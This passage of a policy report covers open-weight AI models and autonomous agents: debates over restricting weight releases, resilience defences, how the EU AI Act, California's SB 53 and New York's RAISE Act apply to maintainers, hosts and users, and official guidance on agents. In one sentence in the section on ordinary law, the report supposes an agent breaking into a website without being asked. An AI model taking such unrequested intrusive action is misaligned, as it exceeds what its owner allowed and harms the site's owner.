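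Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful models, which it could do without publishing any weights. Instead of a ban, he would restrict chip sales, act against distillation and require safety tests, as summarised in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (Constantin, 2026). Masnick objects that these measures would remove much of what makes open models good. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open ones improved more slowly, which doesn't make its argument wrong but is a reason to want independent evidence for it. People also disagree about how much Moonshot owes to distillation. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which has strong reason to complain about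 distillation, doubted that it could explain Kimi K3's performance.

The best argument against restricting releases is that restrictions are hard to enforce. Copies of a published model spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would mainly stop law-abiding American companies from using it. The Biden administration's export controls on model weights reflected this problem. They covered only closed models, according to Just Security, and the Trump administration dropped them in 2025. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them before the weights are public. China may do so before the United States, because Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of Chinese open-weight models. If it imposed them, OpenClaw's owners would keep the Kimi and Qwen models they had downloaded but might not get the next ones.

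Washington has instead tried to make Chinese models less attractive. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. The bill that Congress advanced in September would also publicise the risks of Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Outside government, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models itself. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor" that would legally protect developers who publish weights. Both proposals would make it easier for American users to choose a domestic model, but would not stop anyone from obtaining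 a dangerous one.

### Preparing for models that nobody can recall

If model weights will spread despite restrictions, society can still try to limit the damage that capable models do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and say it "must become central". They favour a broad range of defences, of which training models to behave well is only one.

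For agents, resilience would mean that a hospital keeps backups an intruder cannot reach, a bank confirms unusual payments by a separate route, and software companies repair flaws before an open-weight model can find them. Defenders can do all of this without knowing who runs the agent or which model it uses. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives them several months to prepare.

People who want to restrict weights can answer that some defences take a long time to put in place. A software company may repair a flaw in days, but a hospital might need years to replace old equipment, and vaccines or air filtration against a new disease would be harder still. The case for relying on resilience instead of restricting weights is therefore much stronger for cybersecurity than for biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues expect slow human and organisational change to delay AI's effects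 on society, but it could also delay the defences they want.

### Whom current law reaches

The laws now in force mostly apply to companies that train large models. The table shows how these laws treat a volunteer who maintains part of OpenClaw, a five-person firm that sells hosted OpenClaw agents, and somebody who uses an agent for personal errands.

| Law | Volunteer maintainer | Small hosting firm | Private user |
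|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Largely exempt | Covered for the service it sells | Exempt |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Main bills in Congress, December 2026 | Not the target | Could lose access to a blocked model | Could lose access to a blocked model |

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but it still applies if someone sells the system or puts it into service for a high-risk purpose, such as choosing between job applicants, if the system does something the Act prohibits, or if the Act's transparency rules cover it. Those rules require that people can tell they are dealing with an AI system, so they could cover an OpenClaw agent that messages strangers on its owner's behalf. The duty to design the agent to comply would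 more naturally fall on the foundation than on one volunteer.

The hosting firm cannot rely on the exemption to the same extent, because it charges for the service. If it sells the agent under its own name, it must meet the transparency rules, and much heavier duties could apply if a customer used the agent to screen job applicants. The private user has no duties under the Act for purely personal use. A shopkeeper who used the same agent to answer customers would be a "deployer" and could have some.

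The Act separately exempts developers from some documentation requirements if they publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence. They must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that excludes companies with very many users, as Llama's did, does not qualify. The exemption also does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

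California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no special rule for open weights, but its threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26 operations. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token gives the amount of training data at which Kimi K3, with 104 billion parameters active at a time, would cross each line:

```
EU AI Act:  10^25 / (6 × 104 billion) = about 16 trillion tokens
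SB 53:      10^26 / (6 × 104 billion) = about 160 trillion tokens
```

Moonshot probably crossed the European computing threshold, since the Swiss consortium used 15 trillion tokens to train Apertus, a much weaker model. Moonshot is unlikely to have crossed the Californian threshold unless later stages of training took several times as much computing as the first. A company can therefore publish a model a few months behind the frontier and still fall outside SB 53.

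Developers above California's threshold must publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act applies to large frontier developers above the same revenue threshold and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Even if the hosting firm earned $600 million a year, it would have no duties under either law as long as it only ran other companies' models.

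A firm that adapts a model may also stay outside the rules for developers. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the firm as the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than a third of the original training computation. For Kimi K2.5 that would be about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice what Ai2 used to train its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from scratch, so few small firms could cross the threshold unintentionally.

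OpenClaw's foundation will probably have duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. From December 2027, the act will require organisations that support commercially used open-source software to have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It exempts these organisations from fines and does not place the same duties on individual volunteers.

Bullis counted dozens of AI proposals in Congress in September (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). On 4 December, the newsletter Transformer picked out three, none of which had become law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before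 a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws while placing a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House bill from July, which followed the attack on Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A government with these powers could order Anthropic or an American hosting company to stop serving a model, but it would have no comparable way to stop the copy of Qwen3.8-27B on a home computer.

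Ordinary law still applies to the volunteer and the user. A user who tells an agent to steal passwords commits a crime, whichever model the agent runs. If the agent breaks into a website without being asked, prosecution is harder because such offences usually require intent. The website's owner may have a better chance of success by suing for negligence.

### Official guidance on agents

Guidance gives the hosting firm more practical help than these laws do. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deployment, make specific people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and teach users what it can and cannot do. The hosting firm could follow this advice by giving each customer's agent its own account, requiring approval for payments and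 naming an employee to handle complaints.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which supports industry standards, open protocols and research into agents' security and identity. NIST cannot force anyone to adopt the results, but a common standard would make the certificates in the train ticket example more useful, because a seller could check any issuer's certificate in the same way.

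China's March safety advice and May guidelines encourage the supervised use of agents. Its 2023 rules make companies that offer generative AI to the public responsible for what it produces, and require those whose services could influence public opinion to register their algorithms. These rules are easier to apply to Tencent's agent in WeChat than to a lone programmer who runs OpenClaw with a downloaded model.

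Ruan considers the American and Singaporean work and the EU AI Act necessary but insufficient for agents such as OpenClaw's, because they generally assume that one organisation is in charge. That criticism is convincing, since advice that an organisation should appoint a responsible person is of little use to a student running an agent on a laptop. Ruan also listed 64 functions that institutions should perform for a society of agents, from setting rules to resolving disputes, and found evidence that at most 19 per cent of them were being performed around OpenClaw. That percentage depends heavily on the list, which Ruan derived from a mid-twentieth-century theory of human societies.

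### Few gatekeepers or many owners

Concentration makes supervision easier. If 9,000 of 10,000 OpenClaw owners use the same closed model, a regulator can reach those 9,000 through the model's provider. The provider can correct a fault or block a criminal, but it can also raise prices, favour its own agent or obey a mistaken order. If those 9,000 owners ran models at home instead, no company would have that power, but a regulator who found a dangerous fault would have to persuade 9,000 people to act.

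Sharp and colleagues similarly conclude that neither open nor closed models are inherently fairer. Users of a hosted model don't have to run it themselves, but they depend on the provider. Open weights remove that dependence but give an advantage to people with more computing power and engineering skill.

Even with open weights, a few large companies control messaging, email and payments, so a government that cannot control the model itself will be tempted to rely on those companies to restrict agents. If the law required WhatsApp to admit only registered agents, its owner Meta, which develops its own models, would have a lawful reason to turn away some of OpenClaw's users. Lawmakers could limit that power by imposing the equal-treatment duties that Korinek and Vipra suggest and by requiring services to give reasons when they refuse an agent.
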